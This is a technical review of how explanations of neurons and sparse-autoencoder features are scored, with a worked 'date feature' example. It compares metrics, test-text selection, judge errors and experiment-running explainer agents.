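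Most of the failures occur because the neuron is rarely active. For a simulated neuron active on a fraction γ of inputs, F1 falls by a third in either test and IoU by a half, however small γ is. Accuracy falls by γ/2 when half the labels are removed and by γ when the labels are doubled. Balanced accuracy falls by a quarter when half the labels are removed, but only by γ/(2(1 − γ)) when they are doubled. The date feature has γ = 0.001, so doubling the number of inputs its correct explanation labels would lower F1 by 0.33 and balanced accuracy by 0.0005. When neurons were active on at least 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passed the simulated extra-labels test.

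The 90% mark applies to averages across settings, and F1 did poorly in one of them. On the final layer of a network that classifies photographs of places, removing labels lowered F1 for only 57% of neurons, compared with 99% for correlation. The likely cause is that F1, unlike correlation, needs a cut-off to sort activations into active and inactive. If the cut-off is so high that few inputs count as active, F1 is roughly proportional to precision, which doesn't detect missing labels.

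Cosine similarity performs almost as well as correlation, but it depends on a neuron's average activation because it doesn't subtract the averages as correlation does. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier, which leaves the pattern unchanged, cosine similarity's performance at ranking known explanations dropped to near zero. The other formulas gave the same results as before.

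In the third column, the differences between formulas depend on which wrong explanations are available. With 1,000 image classes as both neurons and candidate explanations, recall ranked the pairings almost perfectly, scoring 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, such as "animal", recall fell to 0.08, while correlation fell only from 0.9998 to 0.94. A comparison therefore can't show whether a formula penalizes the wrong scope if every wrong explanation is about an unrelated subject. This experiment also provides little evidence about neurons in the middle of a network, which may have no correct one-line explanation.

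### What random labels leave out

Deleting labels at random simplifies what happens when an explanation is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, replacing a class with its largest subclass or its smallest superclass. The same formulas passed, although some of those that failed did better than with random labels. Balanced accuracy detected the change to a real superclass for 65% of neurons, compared with 0% for random labels. Real superclasses may often be more than twice the size of the class, which would make the change easier to detect.

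But random deletion is equally likely to remove the labels of strong and weak activations, whereas an explainer that reads top-activating examples tends to keep the strong ones and lose the weak ones. This can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose the date feature has an activation of 10 on wedding announcements and 2 on other dated texts. The mean activation difference is then much higher for "month names in wedding announcements" (10.0) than for "month names used as dates" (2.8). The narrow explanation also has the higher correlation, 0.86 against 0.76, even though correlation passed both tests. Its correlation is higher whenever weddings activate the feature more than about 4.2 times as strongly as other dates do. Its F1 is still 0.18, provided that any activation above zero counts as active.

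One could defend this result by arguing that strong activations matter most, or that the judge should predict how strongly the feature activates as well as whether it does. The explanation "month names used as dates, most strongly in wedding announcements" would let a judge predict both, and would beat the other two explanations on correlation. Someone who wants to know the feature's scope should still calculate recall over all its active texts, because an explanation can get a high correlation by predicting only the strongest activations.

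Random labels don't imitate gerrymandered explanations either, which both miss active texts and cover inactive ones, because neither test makes both changes at once. The formulas that pass would presumably handle the combination, since F1 is only 0.08 for the gerrymandered explanation of the date feature. For the same explanation, inverse AUC is 0.83 and the mean activation difference is 0.67, so those two would be particularly bad choices for detecting gerrymandered explanations.

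A harder problem is that all these formulas use only labels and activations, not the wording that produced the labels. A list and a simple rule that cover the same texts therefore get the same score. Adding items to a list can even raise its score. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), which describes image neurons with logical formulas, warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. It recommends reporting several measures together, including the share of a label's examples that fall in the neuron's chosen activation range and the share of activations in that range that the label covers.

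### A score based on ranking strengths

Some researchers want scores to depend more on activation strength. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose a ranking task called DAME. The judge reads an explanation and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, then ranks the texts by predicted activation strength. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct. Random guessing would get one in six right.

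DAME was compared with other scores on 80 synthetic features, each with a rule that made it strongly active on one kind of text, moderately active on another and inactive on a third. Each feature had a correct explanation and a second one that swapped the strong and moderate kinds, so both covered the same texts. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score for all 80 features. A method that predicts strength on a scale of fixed steps did so for 67, and the methods based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22. Two of those yes-or-no methods gave the higher score to the swapped explanation more often than to the correct one.

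This result shows that yes-or-no scoring discards information about strength, which is true almost by definition. It doesn't show whether DAME penalizes explanations with the wrong scope, because the comparison included none. For the date feature, DAME could even give such an explanation a higher score. If all three texts in a question contain dates, "month names used as dates" gives the judge no reason to rank one above another, so its expected score is one in six. "Month names in wedding announcements" gives the judge a reason to put a wedding announcement first, and would do better whenever the three texts include one. DAME is therefore useful in addition to a test of scope, but not as a replacement for one.

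### Mistakes by the judge

The formulas that penalize breadth on rare features are also sensitive to errors by the judge. Suppose a judge applies the correct explanation of the date feature but misjudges a random 1% of texts. It will accept 9,990 inactive texts and reject ten active ones. Precision falls to 0.09 and F1 to 0.17, slightly below the F1 of "words about time" with a perfect judge, while AUC is still 0.99. A low F1 on a rare feature could come from a broad explanation or from a judge that makes a few errors.

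Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, faced this problem with human raters, who mislabelled about 13% of images. Labelling a whole image dataset for one explanation, with three raters per image, would have cost about $600. They reduced the cost of estimating correlation partly by sampling more of the images that were likely to matter most, either because the neuron was strongly active or because a cheap model predicted that the explanation fitted. To keep this from skewing the estimate towards strongly activating images, they weighted each image by p/q, where p is its probability of selection under uniform sampling and q is its actual probability. This method required about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling.

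Second, they used Bayes' rule to combine the raters' votes with the prior probability that an image fits the explanation. If that probability is 1% and each rater is wrong 13% of the time, one yes vote raises it only to 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%, whereas a majority vote would treat the image as a certain match. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. That reduction was for image classifiers, but the same corrections could apply to a language-model judge if somebody measured its error rate.

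Small test sets add noise to the scores, so even a formula that in principle penalizes explanations with the wrong scope can give unreliable results. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. When they changed only the random draw of activating examples, this share was near zero for simulation, which uses correlation, and 0.07 to 0.18 for detection, which they scored by AUC. Detection was also more consistent than simulation when they changed the explainer model.

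A score also needs a baseline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule that didn't use the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on stored test examples for 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language models that read it. The way the examples had been cropped and marked revealed the answers. As a general remedy, Zhang and Wang suggest subtracting the score that an uninformative prediction gets on the same test. For accuracy on the date feature, that prediction is "never active", which scores 0.999. After subtraction, the right explanation scores 0.001, the narrow one 0.0001 and the broad one −0.008.

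### Scoring specificity by size

A description should be specific enough to exclude inactive texts, but no more specific than the feature. A rating for specificity, such as the five-point scale in *SAEVerbalizer*, covers only the first half of this. Zhang and Wang use a different correction in one of their analyses. It takes the share r of a feature's activations in which a concept is present, which is recall, and adjusts it for the share p of all examples that contain the concept:

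(r − p) / (1 − p)

For "words about time", r is 1 and p is 0.01, so the score is still 1. The correction catches a concept that is present almost everywhere, including when the feature is active, but it has almost no effect on one that covers 1% of a corpus. Zhang and Wang designed it not to penalize incomplete coverage of a concept, so it isn't suitable for judging scope.

The size principle suggests a stricter alternative, in which an explanation has to divide its probability among all the |E| texts it covers. The following score is an illustration of how to use this idea, not an established method. It takes random texts that activate the feature, none of which the explainer has seen, and allows a 5% chance that an activating text lies outside the explanation:

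score = log(0.95 / |E|) if the explanation covers the text

score = log(0.05 / 1,000,000) if it doesn't

Averaging over all the activating texts gives recall · log(0.95/|E|) + (1 − recall) · log(0.05/1,000,000), where the logarithms are natural and 1,000,000 is the size of the corpus. With no explanation, every text has a probability of one in a million, so the baseline is −13.8.

| Explanation | Texts covered | Recall | Average score | Compared with no explanation |
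|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | 1.00 | −7.0 | +6.9 |
| Too broad | 10,000 | 1.00 | −9.3 | +4.6 |
| Too narrow | 100 | 0.10 | −15.6 | −1.8 |
| Gerrymandered | 60 | 0.04 | −16.3 | −2.5 |

An explanation ten times broader than necessary loses 2.3 points, while one ten times too narrow loses 8.6, because nine out of ten activating texts then receive the very low score for uncovered texts. The narrow explanation therefore scores worse than no explanation. The two explanations received the same F1 score.

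The size of this gap depends on the 5% allowance. With an allowance of 50%, the scores are −7.6 for the right explanation, −9.9 for the broad one and −13.6 for the narrow one. The order is the same, but the narrow explanation is now slightly better than no explanation. The test texts must also be a random sample of the texts that activate the feature. On wedding announcements alone, the narrow explanation would score −4.7 and the right one −7.0.

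This score needs only a rough estimate of the extension's size, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the score by only 0.7. But making the estimate still requires running the judge on a sample of the corpus, and a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of texts will make every small extension appear to contain at least 10,000 texts. The score also doesn't penalize a list that happens to cover the right texts.

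### When misses and false alarms differ in cost

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is itself a choice. If each miss carries a penalty m and each false alarm a penalty f, the total penalty for using an explanation is m · FN + f · FP. That is 900m for "month names in wedding announcements" and 9,000f for "words about time". The two are equally bad only if one miss is as bad as ten false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the narrow explanation is better, and accuracy ranks the two correctly.

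A standard way to adjust the balance is to replace F1 with

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. With β = 2, the narrow explanation scores 0.12 and the broad one 0.36. With β = 0.5, the narrow one scores 0.36 and the broad one 0.12.

Someone searching labels for a feature should probably give recall more weight, since an irrelevant result wastes only a few minutes and a missed feature may never turn up. False alarms are more serious in an audit, where the label "negative contractions" on the "can't" feature could lead a reader to blame a verdict on every "don't" and "won't" in the text. McDermott and colleagues give similar advice for ranked predictions. They recommend a score that gives more credit for fixing mistakes low in the ranking when misses are serious, and near the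 top when false alarms are.

Researchers who publish labels for general use can't know which error will matter more to their readers. They can publish precision and recall separately, along with the share of texts on which the feature is active, so that readers can apply their own weights.

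## Choosing the texts for the test

The scores for the date feature so far have used all 1,000,000 texts in the corpus. Real tests use far fewer, often between ten and 200, because a judge has to read each one. The test's designer must therefore choose which active and inactive texts to include, and this choice can change the result as much as the choice of formula.

### Five explanations on four tests

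The table shows the expected accuracy of each explanation on four detection tests, assuming that half the texts in each test are active and half are inactive, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The "strongest" texts are a random selection of the 100 wedding announcements. The undated weddings are the 20 announcements that name a church but give no date, and none of them mentions time.

| Explanation | Strongest active, random inactive | Random active, random inactive | Random active, inactive about time | Random active, undated weddings |
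|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month names used as dates (right) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Month names in wedding announcements | 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Words about time | 99.5% | 99.5% | 50% | 100% |
| January, March, October or a church's name in a wedding announcement | 70% | 52% | 52% | 2% |
| Wedding announcements | 100% | 55% | 55% | 5% |

If the test uses only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, two wrong explanations score the same as the right one, and a third scores half a point lower. The score for "month names in wedding announcements" falls to 55% when the active texts are drawn from the feature's whole activation range, because the judge accepts only one active text in ten. An explanation that covered no texts would score 50%.

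"Words about time" still scores 99.5% on that test, because fewer than one in 100 random inactive texts mentions time. Its score drops to 50% only when the inactive texts are also about time. Using undated wedding announcements as the inactive texts doesn't lower its score, but the explanation "wedding announcements" gets every one of them wrong.

A test can expose a fault in an explanation only if it includes texts for which the explanation wrongly predicts whether the feature activates. If the explanation is too narrow, these are texts outside the described category that activate the feature. If it is too broad, they are texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. If it is based on an incidental detail, they are texts that contain the detail but don't activate the feature.

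Holding some of the strongest texts back from the explainer is a sensible precaution, but it only helps detect explanations that are arbitrary lists. The gerrymandered explanation fits all ten announcements that the explainer read but only 30 of the other 90, so a test on those 90 lowers its accuracy from 100% to 67%. "Month names in wedding announcements" fits all 90 because it describes a real regularity among the strongest texts, so it will pass any test on more of them.

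Breaking down the results of a whole-range test by activation strength makes them more informative. EleutherAI plotted accuracy for each tenth of the range. The wedding announcements are the top tenth of the date feature's activations, so the narrow explanation would have a recall of 1 there and 0 in the other nine tenths. EleutherAI found that the weak activations of real features tend to be less related to the feature's apparent meaning, especially in smaller dictionaries, so some decline in accuracy towards the bottom of the range is normal even for a good explanation, but a sudden drop just below the top is a stronger sign of overfitting.

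### Why random inactive texts reveal so little

If a fraction p of inactive texts would refute an explanation, the chance that n random ones include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used this formula for an imaginary neuron that was active on "2000" but not "2001". For the explanation "words about time", p is 0.009. A sample of five random texts, the number used in the original simulation score, includes a refutation 4% of the time. The chance rises to 17% with 20 texts and 60% with 100, and it takes about 330 texts to reach 95%.

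An explanation may still score well when the test includes a text that refutes it. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive texts, one false alarm lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and most readers would consider 99.5% a success.

Gao and colleagues warned that this failure becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and features become sparser and more specific. Suppose a larger dictionary splits the date feature into twelve, one for each month, and the March feature is active on 83 texts. "Month names used as dates" is now too broad, since it also covers 917 texts with dates in other months. Its precision is 0.08, slightly worse than the 0.10 of "words about time" for the original feature, but the error is roughly ten times harder to find. Fewer than one inactive text in 1,000 is a counterexample, so a random sample of five includes one 0.5% of the time, and a sample of 100 includes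 one 9% of the time.

The feature for "don't stop" and "can't stop" has the same problem. A test has to include "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", and random texts rarely do. Gao and colleagues considered it extremely expensive to measure precision by having GPT-4 simulate the feature on enough text, so they instead used token patterns that a program can check.

### Small tests in current use

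Small tests that use strongly activating texts and random inactive ones are still common. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, use one to evaluate features that represent what a 7-billion-parameter model learned from training on reasoning. They sample 100 features from each of the model's 28 layers. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini reads up to ten top-activating texts and writes a description of 10 to 15 words. It then judges ten texts, five that activate the feature and five random ones from the same collection of reasoning transcripts.

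Hu and colleagues also ran the test with active texts drawn uniformly from all those that activate the feature. Accuracy fell from 0.82–0.84 with the texts that activate the feature most strongly to 0.69–0.73 with the uniform sample. Chance is 0.50, so changing only the active texts removed about a third of the margin over chance.

The lower score could mean that many of the descriptions were too narrow, since the explainer had seen only the strongest texts and had been prompted to be "extremely specific". But weak activations that follow no clear pattern would also lower the score. The paper compares its features with ordinary neurons, which scored 0.80, but it tested the neurons only on their strongest texts, so it is unknown whether their score would have fallen as much on a uniform sample.

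Telling the judge in the prompt that exactly five of the ten texts are active may hide that an explanation is too narrow. Suppose the explanation is "month names in wedding announcements", the five active texts are dated court reports, and the other five texts have no dates. None of the ten fits the explanation, but the court reports come closest, so a judge that chooses five will probably choose those and score 100%. If the prompt left out the number, the judge could reject all ten, and the explanation would score 50%.

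The quality filter in *SAEVerbalizer* uses only activating examples. Nothing in them can contradict a broad explanation, so the language model that applies the filter has to judge from the wording whether an explanation is too broad. Its instructions warn against vague terms such as "things" and "context words", and against explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. "Words about time" has neither fault, yet it would fit every activating example of the date feature. The model might still mark it down for specificity, but a single inactive text mentioning half past six would show that it is too broad with much less guesswork.

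### Where close negatives come from

Close negatives are the obvious remedy, and there are several ways to find them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) selects inactive sentences by similarity and reports that they falsify generated explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. It also observes that generated explanations tend to be too broad, the fault that random inactive texts are least likely to reveal.

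The test's result depends on which active texts the negatives resemble. For the date feature, the inactive texts most similar to the strongest examples are undated wedding announcements. These would lower the score of "wedding announcements" but leave "words about time" with a perfect score. Searching for texts similar to a random sample of active ones would also find court reports and match results without dates. Some of those would mention "yesterday" or a kick-off time, which would lower the score of "words about time".

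The search can also start from the explanation. EleutherAI suggested finding counterexamples with embeddings of explanations, which the embedding score also uses. A search for "words about time" should find texts that fit that explanation, and the feature is inactive on 90% of the texts that fit. This is the most direct way to estimate precision, because it samples from the texts the explanation describes. However, each explanation gets different test texts, so two explanations of the same feature are no longer compared on equal terms. Pooling the texts found for all candidate explanations and testing each candidate on the whole pool would solve this.

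Similar features are another source of negatives. When a large dictionary splits a concept into several features, as with the three base64 features, texts that activate one of them make good negatives for the others. EleutherAI tried this, using the features whose directions in the model were most similar, but left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are active together. For example, "Monday 4 March" may activate a feature for weekdays, but it isn't a negative for the date feature because it activates that too.

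Testing on harder texts can refute an explanation. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that supposedly represent reasoning. They found that some texts without reasoning activate these features, while some paraphrases of top-activating texts do not. This suggests that the features respond to particular words or phrases that often accompany reasoning. A test that used only top-activating reasoning texts and random other texts would have supported the original label.

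Some systems let the explainer look for close negatives before it settles on an explanation. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that can sample across the activation range and search for contrasting inactive texts. This should produce better explanations, but the final test then needs different negatives. An explainer that has seen "half past six" and "yesterday" among the inactive texts could write "words about time, except clock times and yesterday", which fits every text it has seen but still covers "next week".

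### When many features share one label

An explanation may also be too broad to distinguish its feature from others in the same model. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The features came from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts had used only 235 different labels. They gave 101 features the label "plural nouns", and 82% of features shared a label with at least one other.

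McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. If a label a applies to nₐ features, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ nₐ bits to identify the right one. The average over all features is:

Σ (nₐ / 722) · log₂ nₐ = 2.85 bits

This is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) · log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, a third of the total, while 129 of the 235 labels apply to a single feature. The most common labels are mostly about singular and plural nouns or verbs, so the collection probably reflects the project's interests and isn't typical of a whole dictionary.

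Two features in neighbouring layers can correctly share a label if they are active on exactly the same texts. Otherwise, the label has the wrong scope for at least one of them. The experts' notes suggest that the texts often differed, since some of the "plural nouns" features were qualified as active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages. Repeated labels are therefore a useful warning, and checking for them takes very little work because it requires no judge or test texts.

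McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide even more often, but did not measure this. If only exact matches count as collisions, they may collide less often. The human labels average three words, while prompts like the one Hu and colleagues used call for 10 to 15, and two long descriptions seldom match word for word even when they mean the same thing.

To penalize labels that fit several features, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature f, it finds the k features whose active texts overlap most with those of f, according to the Jaccard index:

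J(f, g) = |A_f ∩ A_g| / |A_f ∪ A_g|

For each neighbour g of feature f, the test draws m pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f. The judge reads the explanation of f and estimates the probability that f is active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability.

Suppose one neighbour of the date feature responds to clock times, so a pair might contain "The court sat on 4 March" and "The shop shuts at half past six". The explanation "Month names used as dates" fits only the date text, so it is correct on every such pair. "Words about time" fits both texts and does no better than chance. "Month names in wedding announcements" usually fits neither, so it scores 0.55 if ties count as half.

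However, choosing neighbours by the Jaccard index might never turn up the clock-time feature. If no text activated both features, their index would be 0. A feature that responds to all 120 wedding announcements, dated or not, would have an index of 100/1,020, or 0.10, and would rank higher. If that feature were the neighbour, the inactive texts would be undated wedding announcements, and "words about time" would get a perfect score. Choosing neighbours by the similarity of their directions, as EleutherAI did, might find the clock-time feature. McCann conjectures that different ways of choosing neighbours would rank explanations similarly, but this example gives some reason to doubt it.

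The score is also untested. McCann's analysis did not use a judge, and it provides pseudocode and a compute estimate instead of results. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the score should take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. A proposal that needs less compute divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. That seems a poor substitute, because it lowers the scores of correct explanations of redundant features, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding an irrelevant word.

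McCann argues that detection can't reveal collisions, because it only tests whether an explanation predicts one feature. This is true when the inactive texts are chosen at random. If they were chosen from texts that activate similar features, collisions would lower an ordinary detection score too.

### Hard texts without distorted scores

A test full of close negatives doesn't resemble the corpus, so its scores don't estimate precision and recall on the corpus. This can be corrected by sampling each kind of text separately and weighting the results by how common that kind is. Suppose a judge applies the explanation "words about time" to 50 active texts, 50 inactive texts about time and 50 other inactive texts. It accepts all of the first two groups and none of the third, so its unweighted precision is 0.50. If the corpus contains 1,000 active texts and 9,000 inactive texts about time, weighting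 by those numbers gives the true precision of 0.10.

Weighting also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge applying a perfect explanation wrongly accepts one of the 50 ordinary texts, that mistake counts as 19,800 false alarms (990,000 / 50), and the explanation's estimated precision falls from 1.00 to 0.05. Anyone who uses such weights should check each ordinary text the judge accepts, either by hand or with a stronger judge.

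*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) addresses both problems in tests with human raters. Earlier studies showed raters the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether a description matched them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, and only at the top of the activation range. Their own study estimates the correlation over a whole dataset of 50,000 images. A uniform sample would be nearly useless for this, because if an explanation fits 50 of the images, a random sample of 180 has only about a 16% chance of including any of them.

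Their guided sampling avoids this. With guesses from a cheap image-matching model called SigLIP, the probability of drawing image x is:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_guided(x) + 0.2 · p(x)

Here p is the uniform probability and q_guided is proportional to the size of the image's expected contribution to the correlation. Suppose the explanation and the neuron each pick out one image in 1,000. The guided part is then about 1,000 times as likely to draw an image that appears to fit only one of them as an image that fits neither, and about a million times as likely to draw an image that appears to fit both.

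The uniform part allows for SigLIP's mistakes and keeps q from falling below 0.2 · p, so no image's weight, p/q, can exceed five. But in a sample of 180, an image with a weight of five represents about 1,400 of the 50,000, so one mistaken rating could outweigh 50 genuine matches. The method therefore also needs Bayes' rule to combine the votes.

The savings in the published paper are smaller than those in the earlier version. Guided sampling reduces the number of images by a factor of about 13 instead of 30, and the Bayesian treatment of votes reduces the number of ratings by a factor of about three instead of five. The raters' estimated error rate rose from 13% to 23%. Together, the two techniques still make the study about 40 times cheaper. Evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

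The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method, a one-concept version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to uneven quality and partly to their reliance on the most strongly activating images, which made their explanations too specific. The study didn't test these causes separately, for instance by giving the same methods images from the whole range of activations.

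Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative. They also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need expert knowledge. A cheaper version of the test using only SigLIP's guesses had about 15% more error than the human study. For text features, a small model could similarly screen the corpus for texts that seem to fit an explanation, and the expensive judge could then be used only on those texts and a random sample of the rest.

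## Testing an explanation with newly written texts

Instead of searching a corpus for texts that fit an explanation, a researcher can have a language model write them. The researcher gives this model, the generator, the explanation and asks for perhaps ten sentences that should activate the feature. The researcher then runs the sentences through the model under study. The score, which several papers call generative accuracy, is the share of sentences that activate the feature. The test needs no judge, because the recorded activations show whether each sentence activated the feature. It also works for rare features, for which a corpus may contain few suitable texts.

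### What the score leaves out

The table gives expected scores for the date feature, assuming the generator's texts are a fair sample of everything each explanation covers. The last column counts a text only if its activation exceeds half the feature's maximum. As before, the activation is 10 on dated wedding announcements and 2 on other dated texts.

| Explanation | Any activation | Above half the maximum |
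|---|---|---|
| Month names used as dates (right) | 100% | 10% |
| Month names in wedding announcements | 100% | 100% |
| Wedding announcements | 83% | 83% |
| January, March, October or a church's name in a wedding announcement | 67% | 67% |
| Words about time | 10% | 1% |

The middle column is precision, so "month names in wedding announcements" gets 100%. The test misses the other 900 dated texts, such as court reports, because a generator given this explanation would be expected to write only wedding announcements, however many sentences it is asked for.

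Han et al. and He et al. both count a success only when the activation is above half the maximum. A threshold makes some sense, because weak activations can be unrelated to a feature's main meaning. But for the date feature, it cuts the right explanation's score to 10% and leaves the narrow explanation's score at 100%, so anyone choosing between them by this score would pick the wrong one.

Real generators don't sample fairly either. A model asked for words about time might write far more dates than the corpus contains, and the broad explanation would then score well above 10%. The score therefore measures precision on the texts the generator tends to write.

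Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a more lenient version. The generator writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the explanation passes if the first five have the higher average activation. If the neutral sentences never activate the date feature, the explanation passes when at least one of the first five does. "Words about time" would then pass 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and the gerrymandered explanation would pass 99.6% of the time.

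Oikarinen and colleagues trace the bias towards narrow explanations to missing labels. Tests of this kind usually compare the new texts with ordinary ones and label all the ordinary ones as not fitting the explanation, although some do fit. Suppose a generator writes 20 dated texts and the researcher compares them with the whole corpus, which contains 1,000 dated texts that activate the feature but are labelled as not fitting. The right explanation would have a recall of 20/1,020, or 0.02, and an F1 of 0.04.

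Researchers avoid this absurd result by using metrics such as inverse AUC, which barely change when labels are missing. But these metrics also barely penalize an explanation for being too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision on new texts with recall on existing ones, as the audit of 300 GPT-2 neurons did. Another option is to ignore the labels implied by the generator's prompt and have a separate model judge whether the explanation fits each text, old or new. Both methods require going back to the corpus for existing texts.

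### The 2-4-6 task

Psychologists have studied the same mistake in people. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. Participants proposed other triples, gave a reason for each, and heard whether it fit. They could announce a rule whenever they liked. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

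Someone who guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and would hear "yes" both times. Every triple that fits this guess also fits the hidden rule, so no number of such tests can refute it, but a single test of 1-2-3 would.

Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually found it. According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), the six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it. Those whose first announcement was wrong had proposed only 0.24.

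Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, in which people test cases that they expect to have the property. This strategy can refute a guess that is too broad. The table applies the idea to the date feature, again assuming random texts from inside or outside each explanation:

| Explanation | Chance that one text inside it refutes it | Chance that one text outside it refutes it |
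|---|---|---|
| Month names in wedding announcements | 0% | 0.09% |
| Words about time | 90% | 0% |
| Wedding announcements | 17% | 0.09% |
| January, March, October or a church's name in a wedding announcement | 33% | 0.10% |

Positive tests are clearly better for three of the four explanations. They fail completely for the narrow one, but random texts outside it are hardly better, because so few of them activate the feature. A researcher would need about 3,300 of them for a 95% chance of finding one that does. To expose a narrow explanation with few texts, a researcher has to choose texts that fall just outside it.

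Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to 11 language-model configurations, in 80 games each. Every starting triple fitted at least four plausible rules. The triple 79, 43, 31, for example, could be three primes, three positive numbers or a sequence that never increases. The model guessed the rule, proposed a triple and got a yes or no, for up to 45 turns. With the standard instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the small model Qwen3-8B to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 11 configurations proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

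The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. In the first, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. In the second, they asked for two rules, one for triples that conform and one for those that don't. For the six configurations that reason before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and to 57% with the second. For the other five, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second.

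These models are no longer current, and most of the hidden rules were broad, which favours testing outside one's guess. Success also depends on more than the ratio, since turning on reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models even though their ratios fell. Still, an explainer that designs its own tests may well have the same habit, and the instruction about opposites is easy to adapt to texts.

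### Changing one thing at a time

Applied to a text, that instruction produces a minimal edit, which starts from a text that activates the feature and changes a single element. Here are two edits of an invented wedding announcement:

| Text | Activation | Wrong explanations refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Tom will marry at St Luke's Church on 4 March | 10 | None |
| Ana and Tom will marry at St Luke's Church on Saturday | 0 | Words about time; wedding announcements; the gerrymandered list |
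| Ana and Tom will vote at St Luke's Church on 4 March | 2 | Month names in wedding announcements; wedding announcements; the gerrymandered list |

Two sentences are enough to refute all four wrong explanations, but only if the second edit counts as active. With a threshold of half the maximum, an activation of 2 would count as inactive and seem to support the narrow explanation.

A tester can check each qualifier in an explanation by writing texts that leave it out. For "month names in wedding announcements", the tester writes some texts with month names but no weddings, and others with weddings but no month names. If the feature still activates without a qualifier, that qualifier is unnecessary and the explanation is too narrow. If the feature does not activate, the qualifier matters, at least in texts like these. Using several texts per qualifier is safer than using one, because an edit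 can also change how the model splits a word into tokens.

The audit of GPT-2 neurons used an edit of this kind when it replaced adjectives with their opposites. But edits produce only texts similar to those the tester already has. If the date feature were also active on Java error messages, no plausible edit of a wedding announcement would reveal it, so the tester would still have to search a corpus.

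### Explainers that run experiments

SAGE, the system that corrected the label "negative contractions" to "can't", runs such tests while writing an explanation. GPT-5, which performs every role in the system, reads the ten top-activating examples and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. For each hypothesis, it writes a test text, sees the feature's real activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis or tries another text. In a final review, it can request more tests, including negative controls, before it combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

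The controls can show that an explanation is too broad. One feature had the Neuronpedia label "multithreading synchronization", meaning code that stops parallel tasks from interfering with each other. SAGE confirmed that locks in Python, C++ and Java code activated the feature, but "He turned the lock on the door" did not.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. They also had a judge predict the activation of each token in held-out texts with high, medium and low activations. The accuracy of these predictions, which they call predictive accuracy, was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

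Predictive accuracy is the study's closest measure of recall. An explanation that missed the weaker activations should score badly on it, and SAGE's explanations scored slightly better overall, so their extra detail can't have reduced coverage much on average. But most of the improvement was on texts written from the explanations. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy almost doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23, while predictive accuracy stayed at 0.65. Reporting recall separately for each part of the activation range would show whether some features gained precision and lost coverage.

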